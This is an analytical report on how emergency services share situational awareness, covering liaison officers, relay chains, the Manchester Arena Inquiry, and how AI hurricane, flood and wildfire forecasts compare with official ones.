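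In April 2011 a gunman killed six people and himself at a shopping mall. Police found a letter in his car threatening to bomb several malls. The commander at the scene did not know whether this mall was one of them, so he stopped the forensic investigation and evacuated the building. Teams elsewhere debated for two and a half hours, concluded that the mall was safe, and gave clearance to resume work. The investigators refused to go back in until an explosives scout had searched the building. They had been told the mall was safe but had no reason to trust that conclusion with their lives, and they wanted to know who had the authority to make it.

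When two large cranes fell onto houses and shops in 2015, responders evacuated 35 properties besides the four that the cranes had hit. By noon the next day, officials had declared 28 of the 35 safe. The fire commander from the previous evening returned, found the rubble as unstable as before, and ordered the residents out again. Off-site teams had reasonably been trying to limit disruption to people's lives. Their list of addresses showed each home's status but not how little anyone knew about the stability of the rubble.

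This is better evidence than exercises can provide, although it comes from one town and the same officer led the tactical response each time. Treurniet and Wolbers conclude that teams got past such episodes only when they discussed interpretations and interests directly, and they suggest adding phone, radio and video links alongside the shared system. In *Using a Public Safety Radio Network for Information Negotiation*, a study of the Norwegian emergency radio network, Steen-Tveit likewise notes that existing tools mainly convey facts. She finds that people need to negotiate some matters by voice, including how severe the situation is.

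Training together may also help. Police, fire and ambulance crews in the Norwegian town of Mandal have held one-hour joint exercises several times a year since 2002. Ten participants told Steen-Tveit that the exercises helped them understand one another better, know what equipment the others carried, and use the shared radio channel more efficiently. These are their own impressions, and there was no comparison town, but the training is cheap.

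### Would a summary or a coordinator help?

The trading zone takes time. Wolbers and Boersma recommend pauses for reflection in command meetings, but accept that these are hard to balance against the need for speed. Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes (2016), in *Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams*, note that time is short in a crisis that flares up and ends quickly. They tested two ways of making information easier to handle.

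Experienced Belgian emergency managers and police, fire and medical officers worked in 16 teams of four. Each team had a general coordinator and one officer for each service. The teams worked through a 50-minute simulation of either a derailed train leaking hazardous materials or a firebombed bar with people missing. Software sent them texts, images, film and sound.

Half the teams received only this raw information. The other half also received a summary of it every five minutes, which added nothing new. Within each half, in some teams the coordinator received all the information and passed it on, while in the others each officer directly received the information for their own role. This made four conditions with four teams in each.

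Every ten minutes the researchers paused the simulation for a minute and asked participants to rate three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D), and how much attention they had available (A). The score is

SA = U − (D − A)

and runs from −5 to 13. Someone who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and available attention at 4 scores 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. Two experienced crisis managers also watched each team and rated it on the same scale. In the table, the team averages include the coordinators.

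| Information | Who received it | Team's own score | Coordinator's own score | Observers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Each officer | 3.43 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| Raw plus summaries | Each officer | 4.30 | 4.65 | 2.35 |
| Raw | Coordinator | 4.73 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Raw plus summaries | Coordinator | 3.48 | 0.70 | 3.18 |

Teams rated their awareness highest when raw information went through a coordinator. Ratings were significantly lower when raw information went to each officer, which is the usual arrangement, and when teams used a coordinator and summaries together. Coordinators in the combined arrangement did very badly and rated the demand on their attention at 6.75 out of 7.

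Van de Walle and colleagues think that these overloaded coordinators lowered everyone's awareness. The scores for each role only partly support this. Excluding the coordinators, the officers in those teams averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.8 of officers under the usual arrangement but lower than the 5.1 of officers whose coordinators had no summaries. Much of the drop in the team average comes from the coordinators' own scores.

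They advise choosing one measure or the other. They favour a coordinator with raw information when officers must act fast and fairly independently, and summaries for everyone when many organisations have to cooperate. Extra summaries could burden a coordinator even if an AI system wrote them, because somebody still has to read them.

The results are suggestive at best. The analysis treats 320 ratings as independent, but they came from only 16 teams whose members each rated themselves five times, so the differences are less certain than the statistics imply. The score also measures how aware people feel, so a team that is confidently wrong can score well. Observers thought that teams with both a coordinator and summaries understood the situation best, but the members of those teams rated their own understanding lowest of the four conditions. The researchers did not check either group's judgments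 against the facts of the scenario, although they had written it and could have done so.

### Letting each user define the picture

Another way to reduce the load is to give people different pictures. van Dijk (2015), in *Situation Awareness in Crisis Situations*, describes a user-defined operational picture that the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed for the Ministry of Defence. Users decide which information to include at the source. They can hide items that do not interest them, add notes and drawings, and merge several vehicles into one symbol. The prototype also fades the symbol of a person or vehicle as the last sighting gets older, so users can see which positions are out of date.

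This design fits the theory of distributed awareness well, since Stanton and colleagues hold that people's views of an incident must be compatible but need not be identical. A hospital planner could keep casualties and ambulance routes on her screen and hide the hydrants.

Users choose what to see based on what they think is relevant, and they can be wrong. The municipal officer in the asbestos case might well have filtered out the fire service's measurements because he did not expect to need them. No filter would have shown the medical officer the pupils' ages, since nobody had collected them. Two commanders with different settings could also misunderstand each other if each assumes that the other has the same map. The prototype helps prevent this by letting users look at one another's views and send snapshots.

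It is hard to say how well this would work in a real emergency. Six Dutch soldiers tried the prototype on a military base, with two vehicles and one suspicious car. The test checked that the functions worked in the field, and van Dijk left it to later research to find out whether the concept helps people do their jobs.

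## How does information pass between agencies, and what do liaison officers add?

In a large emergency, information may pass through several people before it appears on a shared map. Each of them tends to shorten it, and any of them can misunderstand it. Liaison officers carry information between organisations, and good ones also explain what it means to people who do a different job, which a map does poorly.

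### From a garden fire to a phone alert

Suppose an engine crew at an American wildfire sees embers blow across Ridge Road, which command believes is the edge of the fire. The crew tells its division supervisor, who runs all the crews on one stretch of that edge. A public warning based on the report goes out 35 minutes later.

| Time | Who passes it on | What they say | What the next person no longer learns |
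|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Engine crew | Embers are over Ridge Road. Three gardens are alight and we can put out two. | How dry the gardens farther east look |
| 9:46 | Division supervisor | Spot fires east of Ridge Road. The crew needs help. | How many fires there are, and that the crew can handle two |
| 9:53 | Operations section chief | The fire has crossed Ridge Road. I need five more engines. | That the fires were small, and when anyone last saw them |
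| 10:00 | Incident commander | Evacuate Zone 12. | Why |
| 10:04 | County's agency representative | Command wants Zone 12 out by the southern road. | How sure command is, and whether Zone 13 is next |
| 10:15 | Emergency operations centre | Wildfire near you. Leave Zone 12 now by the southern road. | Where the fire is |

The crew may have to wait for a clear radio channel, and it will probably fight the fire before describing it. The supervisor hears from several crews and may mistake two accounts of the same gardens for separate outbreaks. The operations chief's job is to move engines, so he turns the report into a request for engines. The commander turns it into a decision, and people after that receive the decision without the evidence. The agency representative may be on another call when the commander makes it. Los Angeles County had such a representative at the command post for the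 Eaton fire. Staff at the operations centre then have to draw the zone, check the route and fit the warning into a phone alert, which in the United States holds at most 360 characters.

Most of this shortening is sensible, because a resident does not need to know how many gardens are burning. But the age of the observation matters to everyone who acts on it, and it is lost halfway along the chain. If the crew puts out all three fires by 9:55, that news has to pass through the same chain, where nobody farther along is expecting it. If the fires spread instead, the alert writer lacks the information to work out that Zone 13 also needs a warning.

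A message is also more likely to be lost over a long chain than at any single hand-off. If each of the six hand-offs gets the essential point across nine times in ten, and nobody checks, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Removing two hand-offs raises this to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Keeping all six but having each listener repeat the message back raises it to 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, if this catches half the errors. These numbers are made up and assume that a mistake at one hand-off does not make another more likely, but checking may help more than shortening the chain.

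### What ambulance crews say about the chain

In emergency medicine, information passes from caller to dispatcher to ambulance crew to hospital. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians about this process in June and July 2025. Nineteen described information getting worse as it travelled, and one compared it to "a game of telephone".

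Some information is lost before it reaches the dispatcher because frightened callers describe patients badly. The dispatcher's categories then remove more detail. One clinician said that New York's system labels any injury "injury major", whether it is a hurt toe or an amputation, and that the notes attached to a call are not always accurate. This clinician had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Another described hearing over the radio that a patient was unresponsive and, seconds later, reading a note that listed seizures.

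At the hospital, the crew has to remember what it found and did, often after an exhausting drive, and explain it to busy staff. One paramedic said that nurses and doctors sometimes send a patient to the waiting room because they don't take the crew seriously or because the crew didn't convey how ill the patient was.

In one case, a paramedic with a critical patient in a remote area wanted a helicopter launched but had no direct contact with the paramedic on the way, so the findings had to go through somebody else. The second paramedic said not to launch, which the first blamed on poor communication and a lack of trust. Because the message was relayed, the second paramedic could not question the first, who could see the patient.

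Clinicians cope by checking everything themselves when they arrive. This works when the patient is in front of them, but operations centre staff can't inspect Ridge Road themselves.

These are recollections, and 12 of the 25 clinicians were basic-level technicians with an average of about two and a half years' experience. We can't tell from the study how often messages go wrong or how many patients suffer as a result. But the clinicians worked for many services, and their accounts are similar enough to suggest that the problem is common.

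### What liaison officers translate

Messages usually lose information as they pass between agencies, but a liaison officer can add what their own agency knows. For example, suppose a meteorologist at a wildfire forecasts that the wind will start blowing from the south at 4 p.m. A fire behaviour analyst works out that the quiet northern side of the fire will then become its front, with flames too high for crews on foot. The power company's representative realises that a power line crossing that side supplies the pumps that fill the hydrants. The commander now knows that the hydrants may fail soon after 4, which nobody could have learned from the weather forecast alone.

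The US National Weather Service sends incident meteorologists to large fires, where they forecast for particular canyons and ridges. Fire behaviour analysts combine the weather with slope and vegetation to estimate where a fire will go, how fast and how fiercely. For floods and storms, forecasters advise emergency managers from an office, turning forecasts into deadlines. For example, they might translate "gusts of 60 miles an hour by evening" into "do not count on aircraft after five".

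Agency representatives explain what their organisations can do and why they sometimes can't. In *Spanning boundaries to support effective multi-agency coordination in emergency management*, Curnin (2015) quotes an Australian transport officer on clearing a road after a landslide. Emergency services expect the road to open once the debris has gone, but the transport agency also has to check that it is structurally safe before reopening it. Explaining such differences is much of what happens in the trading zone that Wolbers and Boersma describe.

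Curnin also watched liaison officers for two days in a state emergency operations centre during a bushfire emergency. The centre had its own meteorologist and fire behaviour analyst, who presented the day's outlook with the duty manager at a half-hour morning briefing. The centre held four briefings a day on average. All the officers he observed attended and said they valued the briefings, but only one commented or asked for information in the two days. The specialists therefore learned very little from the briefings about what the other agencies knew or needed.

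The officers still used the forecasts. Two of them checked maps of the fire's predicted spread to see whether the fire threatened their agencies' assets, which the fire analyst could not judge.

People shared much of the other news in conversation, so where they sat mattered. When somebody warned the officers in the main room about a change in the fire, Curnin asked the officers in an adjacent room, and none of them had heard. They also could not open the fire-prediction software until the centre's managers set up a screen for them.

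Information mostly flowed out of the centre. Liaison officers read its emails and sent summaries to their own agencies, but they had little means of adding information to the email system. They could tell a staff member in person and know the message had arrived, but anyone outside the conversation would miss it. Curnin concludes that centres like this one lose intelligence held by visiting liaison officers. He observed only one centre, but others can easily check for the same problem by asking a liaison officer where she would enter information that only she has.

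### Trusting someone you have just met

A commander who acts on a liaison officer's word may be trusting someone he met an hour ago. In the 1990s the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called the trust that forms in temporary groups, which have no time to build it gradually, "swift trust". People in such groups deal with one another mainly as roles, as when a patient trusts an anaesthetist without knowing anything about her personally.

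Swift trust depends on people knowing what each role involves. For *Role Clarity, Swift Trust and Multi-Agency Coordination* (2015), Curnin, Owen and colleagues interviewed 32 liaison officers who worked in three Australian operations centres. Half came from emergency services and half from infrastructure organisations such as power, water and transport companies.

Both groups thought clear roles were important, but they differed on who should make them clear. The infrastructure officers complained that emergency services did not understand what they were there for, and one from an energy company had to explain this to about 50 people during a single event. The emergency services officers thought visitors should know their own jobs better, and one recalled energy company staff who sat at a computer without really knowing their roles. Nobody said who was responsible for fixing this. Curnin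 and colleagues recommend that liaison officers briefly explain their role to everyone on first contact, and that organisations rehearse unfamiliar situations together beforehand.

The paper overstates its evidence when it says it verifies the effect of role clarity. Its interviews show that liaison officers believe role clarity helps, but Curnin and colleagues did not measure trust, or compare centres where roles were clear with centres where they were not. Similarly, interviews with 130 Israeli combat soldiers found that troops from different units often dealt with one another according to their roles. That research didn't test role clarity in emergency centres either, but the advice takes very little effort to follow, and Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC's *Dr Steven Curnin* reports that several Australian state control centres have put his findings into their doctrine for liaison officers.

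A clear role includes knowing what the liaison officer can decide. American agency representatives can commit their agencies, but in the United Kingdom JESIP's *Introduction to the Joint Doctrine* (2024) gives this authority to commanders, whom it defines as people with delegated authority to decide for their organisation. A liaison officer without this authority can explain that the power company could cut the current to a street, but has to phone the company to get it done. This adds another hand-off, and the commander may wrongly believe the matter is settled.

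### The Manchester Arena attack

British emergency services have a formal answer to most of these problems, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Under JESIP, commanders from different services should meet in one place, communicate, coordinate, jointly understand the risks and share situational awareness. JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024) also sets a standard format, M/ETHANE, for the first report from a scene, which includes the exact location, the hazards and the number of casualties. The services had adopted JESIP and trained people in it before 22 May 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena.

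The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) concluded that JESIP, the UK framework for joint working between emergency services, failed on the night of the 2017 bombing. Commanders did not meet in one place, and the services did not communicate effectively.

According to the Inquiry's chronology, people in the different services chose four places to gather between 22:40 and 22:51. The fire service's liaison officer, Station Manager Andrew Berry, sent crews to Philips Park fire station. British Transport Police chose a car park. The ambulance service sent vehicles to Manchester Central fire station, and its first paramedic at the scene then asked for every ambulance to come to Hunts Bank, beside the arena. Six ambulances did not leave Manchester Central until 23:06, 12 minutes after the first fire engine from that station had reached Philips Park.

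The people judging the danger from a distance did not know what those inside thought of it. Firearms officers made a first check of the City Room at 22:43. Inspector Michael Smith, the police commander at the scene, went in at 22:47 and thought it safe enough for rescuers without special protection. The firearms officers and the only paramedic who entered in the first 44 minutes agreed. According to the Inquiry, nobody from any service asked Smith what he thought. Only three paramedics went in to sort and treat the injured, while police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising boards and crowd barriers.

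Also at 22:47, Inspector Dale Sexton, the police duty officer, declared Operation Plato, the plan for an attack by armed terrorists on the move, but did not tell the other services. Sexton had learned of the bombing at 22:34, and within six minutes he held four command roles. Saunders found that he was soon overburdened and that this "affected who received information" (*Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*, Police Professional, 2022). Other services struggled to reach him. The Independent reported evidence that British Transport Police's control room had no direct line to its counterparts, so its staff had to dial 999 and queue with the public.

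Berry's actions show how a liaison officer can make things worse. ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021) describes his job as advising the fire service's own commanders and telling other agencies what the service could offer, but on the night he decided where the crews would wait. He chose Philips Park, three miles from the arena, and rejected a police inspector's suggestion of a car park close to the arena, according to The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene 'led to fire crews arriving two hours later'*. He reached Philips Park himself at 23:40, an hour after he first heard of the attack. Firefighters took six minutes on average to reach an incident, but they entered the City Room more than two hours after the first call to Berry, when every living casualty had already left.

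The fire service had a liaison officer with a defined role and enough influence to move its crews. But he was not with the people who could see the scene, and he gave more weight to his own view of the danger than to that of a police officer who was there. Other services could have corrected this if they had noticed that the firefighters were missing. Most of their staff did not, and the Inquiry took this as a sign that they did not understand what firefighters could contribute. Curnin's infrastructure officers had made much the same complaint about the emergency services.

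Another explanation, from the psychologist Nicola Power in The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services*, is that people strongly attached to their own service may see a new joint structure as a threat, and that they fall back on their own group under pressure. This may well have contributed, but an overloaded duty officer and missing phone lines would have caused much of the same breakdown in communication even among people eager to cooperate.

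Saunders considered recommending that the services abandon JESIP, but decided against it because the witnesses agreed that its principles were the best way to help the injured. He asked for more and better practice. He concluded that one of those who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better.

His report also has a useful rule for disagreements. No service has to accept another's assessment of risk, but if one has more situational awareness, the others should have a good reason for rejecting its view. Under this rule, Berry could still have refused the nearer car park, but he would have needed a better reason than general caution.

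The Manchester Arena Inquiry recommends that anyone giving an update establish when the listener last received one, so that the listener doesn't miss anything that has happened since. It also recommends that every police force have a hotline to the duty officer when Operation Plato is in force. NFCC's *Clear multi-agency communication*, guidance from the UK's fire chiefs, says that control rooms should exchange information with other agencies rather than broadcast it, and should keep a record. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, the service has since placed a liaison officer beside the police duty officer and set up a dedicated radio channel.

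### What could software take over?

Software could already pass on some of this information. When Hou and colleagues asked clinicians to imagine a perfectly accurate AI system, transcribing speech was among the 11 kinds of use they suggested. With a transcript, the alert writer in the Ridge Road example could look up the crew's own words and see that they were 35 minutes old. Transcripts would also have reached Curnin's officers in the adjacent room, if somebody had given the warning over a radio. Software could track when each person last received an update too, as the Inquiry wants people to do.

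Of the 25 clinicians, 19 also worried about AI errors and invented information, 15 about extra workload and distraction, and 13 about privacy law. One said that the AI tools some dispatch services already use end up asking a few very basic questions. Most of the clinicians had never used the systems they were discussing, so their concerns are useful for deciding what to test but are weak evidence of how well the tools work. Bad audio is a likely problem, since crews already mishear dispatchers who mumble or talk fast. A transcript should therefore come with the recording.

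Hou and colleagues recommend that AI stay silent during the most serious calls because clinicians rarely want it while assessing and treating patients. Their own results suggest otherwise, since 10 of the 11 suggested uses would apply during that work. A stronger argument for silence is that a clinician with a dying patient has little attention to spare. Sexton had little to spare either, and more transcripts on his screen would have given him more to read, much as extra summaries burdened the coordinators in the Belgian experiment.

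Automatic relay would have sent news of Operation Plato to the fire and ambulance services within seconds. That news alone might have kept even more rescuers away, because they would have learned that police suspected armed terrorists but not that officers inside thought the room was safe enough. Smith's opinion mattered most, but no relay could have passed it on because nobody had asked him for it.

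A good liaison officer would have asked. An AI system might also ask, for instance when it detects that a commander is about to hold back ambulances and nobody has consulted the police inside. This seems well within reach of current systems, and it would extend the checklists that the Inquiry recommends for commanders. People would still have to answer, and they might be slower to answer software than a colleague beside them whose job they understood.

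Authority is harder to hand over. A power company could let software pass on its decisions, or even make small ones within set limits, but someone at the company still has to answer for them. Similarly, one of the clinicians said they would still be liable if AI advice was wrong.

Software could also skip the chain. In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, emergency managers Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello imagine a flood in which an AI forecasting system warns residents directly and a navigation app sends them along evacuation routes while officials are still meeting. The residents gain time, but officials then have to check routes that people are already driving and make their own warnings match. A liaison officer from the company that runs the app could have told officials what the app was about to send.

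Hou and colleagues plan to try prototypes in training and simulations before using them on real calls. Such a trial could compare what a crew said with what reached the alert writer, with and without transcription. It should also count how often the alert writer still had to phone a liaison officer to ask what the words meant.

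## What do AI forecasts add to the picture, and when do they lose touch with events?

An AI forecast can give a response team an estimate of where the hazard will be hours or days from now, which no field report contains. This supports projection, the third level of awareness in Endsley's model. The best learned model now predicts hurricane paths more accurately than official forecasters at most ranges. The evidence for floods and wildfires is thinner. For all three hazards, a forecast diverges from events unless somebody keeps correcting it.

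### How a learned model makes a forecast

Physics-based and learned weather models both start from a grid of values, such as pressure, wind and temperature, that describes the current atmosphere. A physics-based model then solves the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer. A learned model uses a neural network that engineers have trained on decades of past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that most current learned models are trained on reanalyses, which are global reconstructions of past weather based on observations.

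The network predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, repeating this until it reaches the end of the forecast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that can run 15 days ahead in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Its grid squares are 28 kilometres across, much coarser than a specialised hurricane model's. This should be a handicap, because a coarse grid blurs the narrow ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's eye. The engineers also trained the network on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which probably helps, but Google DeepMind calls it an open question how the model forecasts so accurately at this resolution.

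Forecasters can't tell from a single forecast how far to trust it, so they make an ensemble, a set of forecasts with small differences, and look at how widely the results spread. Physics-based ensembles usually vary the starting conditions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind WeatherNext, which varies the network itself. The network learns during training which variations give a realistic spread.

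Training rewards a low value of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here y is what happened, and X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term is the average miss, and the second reduces the score when the forecasts are spread out. Lower scores are better. For example, suppose the wind in a town reaches 60 knots. An ensemble of 40, 50 and 60 knots has an average miss of 10 and an average gap between draws of 8.9, so it scores 10 − 4.4 = 5.6. An ensemble with all three forecasts at 50 also misses by 10 but has no spread, so it scores 10. If the wind had reached exactly 50 knots, the second ensemble would have scored 0 and the first 2.2. Over many forecasts, the network scores best when its confidence matches its accuracy.

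Alet and colleagues found that the ensembles capture how the weather in different places varies together, even though training scored each location separately. Emergency managers need to know this to judge whether two rivers are likely to flood on the same night.

The model runs so quickly that forecasters can generate many more scenarios. DeepMind produced 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a dangerous outcome, such as a sudden strengthening before landfall, has a 1% chance, a 50-member ensemble will contain no example of it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). With 1,000 members, this happens less than once in 20,000 times. These figures assume that the model gives the outcome the right probability. A thousand forecasts from the same model and starting data will also share that model's mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

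### Hurricane tracks in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the path of each tropical storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff measure the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows average errors in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles). The DeepMind figures are for the average of its ensemble, and the European model is a leading physics-based one.

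| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: European | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

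For Atlantic storms, the DeepMind model's error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. At five days, its error was slightly larger in the Atlantic but 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific. The five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart, so the larger error there may be due to chance. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available.

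The Center also measures skill, which is the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline that uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's error at three days in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's error was 77% smaller and the official forecast's was 72% smaller. Both were very good, but human forecasters could consult the DeepMind model as the season went on, and the official errors would probably have been larger without it.

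Google DeepMind says its model gives forecasters an extra day, because its three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The gain over the official forecast is smaller. Interpolating between the published 2025 results shows that DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecast was about as accurate as the official 63-hour forecast, a gain of nine hours. In the eastern Pacific, the gain at four days was about 20 hours. Even nine hours is useful to a county that needs a day and a half to evacuate its coast.

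DeepMind had less of an advantage in predicting how strong storms would become. In the Atlantic, its three-day error in wind speed was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast.

Human forecasters did best on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The Center scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts scored higher than the models they were compared with in both ocean basins.

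Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, shows how human forecasters and AI can work together. Almost three days before it hit, when Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, the National Hurricane Center warned that it would arrive as a Category 5, the strongest category (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025). The Center's strength forecasts beat every model at nearly every range. But *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* also credits improved regional models and AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict more extreme strengthening.

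### Hurricane Isaias and the 2026 season

The Center published its 2025 review in March 2026, so the 2026 figures are still preliminary. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports a comparison through 6 September by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the Center's.

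The Atlantic produced only one hurricane in 2026, Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). Physics-based models initially predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

The forecasters had to choose between these predictions while the storm was still at sea. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 a.m. on 8 October, the physics-based models predicted a track farther west and the AI models one farther east. The forecaster leaned towards the DeepMind model and a corrected blend of several models, because they had performed best that year, and kept the forecast track close to the previous one.

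That official track would have brought the centre ashore near the Alabama–Florida line, roughly 65 miles west of Destin. The hurricane warning still covered the town, because it stretched from Mississippi to well east of Destin. An emergency manager who looked only at the track line would have been less prepared than one who looked at the warning area.

Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports a comparison of the ensembles that the weather company HurriLab made after landfall. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late and too far west. For a county planning an evacuation, a storm that arrives a day earlier than forecast is probably worse than one that lands 50 miles from the forecast location, since people may still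 be on the roads.

DeepMind's forecast of Isaias's strength was less accurate than the Center's. Isaias is also only one storm, and physics-based models did better on some others in 2025, according to the National Weather Service.

Many of the people scoring the model have also worked with its makers. Google DeepMind lists Franklin, Cangialosi, Martinez and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, as co-authors of its paper on the model. This is little reason to doubt the track errors, because the distance between a forecast position and an observed one would be hard to bias. But it is a reason to look at whole seasons rather than the storms people choose to write about.

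### What human forecasters add

The best argument against an emergency service using DeepMind's tracks directly, even if they are more accurate, is that they can change too much from one forecast to the next. Lowry reports that when Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the Center's. Forecasters deliberately move their track gradually until they are sure that a shift in the models is a real trend, and accept some loss of accuracy. An evacuation that starts, stops and starts again may be worse than one based on a slightly less accurate forecast.

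Human forecasters also use a storm's predicted track to work out its hazards, such as which coasts will flood and which counties will lose power. They can compare several kinds of model, too. Hogsett points out in the Center's Q&A that learned and physics-based models make different kinds of error, so comparing them shows forecasters more of what might happen. When the models disagreed about Isaias, the disagreement was useful because it showed everybody that the landfall point was uncertain.

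In the same source, Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The Center's own 2025 track errors don't support the claim about skill. The claim about consistency is better supported, although the published comparison, which covers 2023 to 2025, leaves out the DeepMind model.

AI models' forecasts are also harder to explain. Forecasters can often trace a physics-based model's mistake to something like a badly placed weather system. Michael Lowry told Meszaros that with AI models, forecasters don't know why a forecast was right or wrong. Slides from the Center, *What the Models Are Telling Us*, rate the DeepMind and European AI models as good for track and intensity but not for analysing a storm's environment. A forecaster who wants to know whether dry air will weaken a storm therefore still needs other tools.

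Not every AI model is as good. The European centre that produces the physics-based model in the table also has an AI model. According to Lowry, it predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse than a simple baseline at predicting strength. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. Their correction reduced the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but they initially applied it only to the single forecast, not the ensemble. A county that planned around the uncorrected model might have known where a storm would hit but badly underestimated its strength.

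Emergency managers see the remaining uncertainty as a cone around the official track. The Center sizes the circles that make up the cone so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside them. For 2026, the circle three days ahead in the Atlantic has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The centre of the storm can be expected to fall outside the circle one time in three, and damaging winds and flooding often reach well beyond the centre. For a hospital near the edge of the cone, remembering that the danger extends past the edge matters more than a 15-mile improvement in the average error.

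### Floods

Flood forecasts are harder to score this way because there is no single storm centre to measure from. A river model must estimate how much rain will fall, how much will reach the river and how high the water will rise at each point along it. Physics-based models calculate these steps. A learned model learns the relationship between weather, terrain and river flow from rivers with gauges, and can then apply it to rivers without them.

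Matias and Brandt (2026) say in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Google's models forecast river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries, and flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. These lead times don't measure how often the warnings come true. A commander using such a forecast would also want to know, for rivers like hers, what share of floods the model predicted and what share of its warnings were followed by a flood.

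Good training data on flash floods is also scarce, because city streets rarely have gauges. Google used its Gemini model to turn millions of public reports into a dataset of past floods, but places where people seldom report floods will probably have fewer examples. A forecasting model trained on this dataset may then miss floods in the same places as the emergency call system, and a team might mistake their agreement for confirmation that there is no flood.

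Gaps in a forecasting tool's training data can mislead responders. *Ready for the Next Storm* (Lambert, Rose and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier tool from the company One Concern that estimated which areas would be most at risk in a flood. Because its training data was limited, it relied too much on how many people lived in an area and underestimated the danger in commercial districts. The mistake doesn't seem to have caused serious harm, but a team that trusted the map could have left a business district full of workers until last. The clear, attractive display that drew responders to the tool would not have revealed the problem.

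### Finding, following and predicting wildfires

AI now does three different jobs in wildfire response, and success at one says little about the others.

Falconer (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* that agencies in the western United States use AI to search camera and satellite images for new fires, which lets them send crews sooner. Google is helping to build FireSat, a group of satellites meant to find fires about five metres across anywhere on Earth, with new images every 20 minutes.

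Tracking means working out where a known fire is now. Google maps active fire boundaries in 34 countries, and FireGuard does similar tracking for US responders. FireGuard updates every 15 minutes at best, so a fire moving at two miles an hour can travel half a mile between updates.

Predicting spread is the hardest of the three. The usual models use the wind, the slope, and the type and dryness of the vegetation to calculate how fast a fire will move. An error in any of these inputs grows as the forecast runs, and a small change in the wind can send the fire into a different valley.

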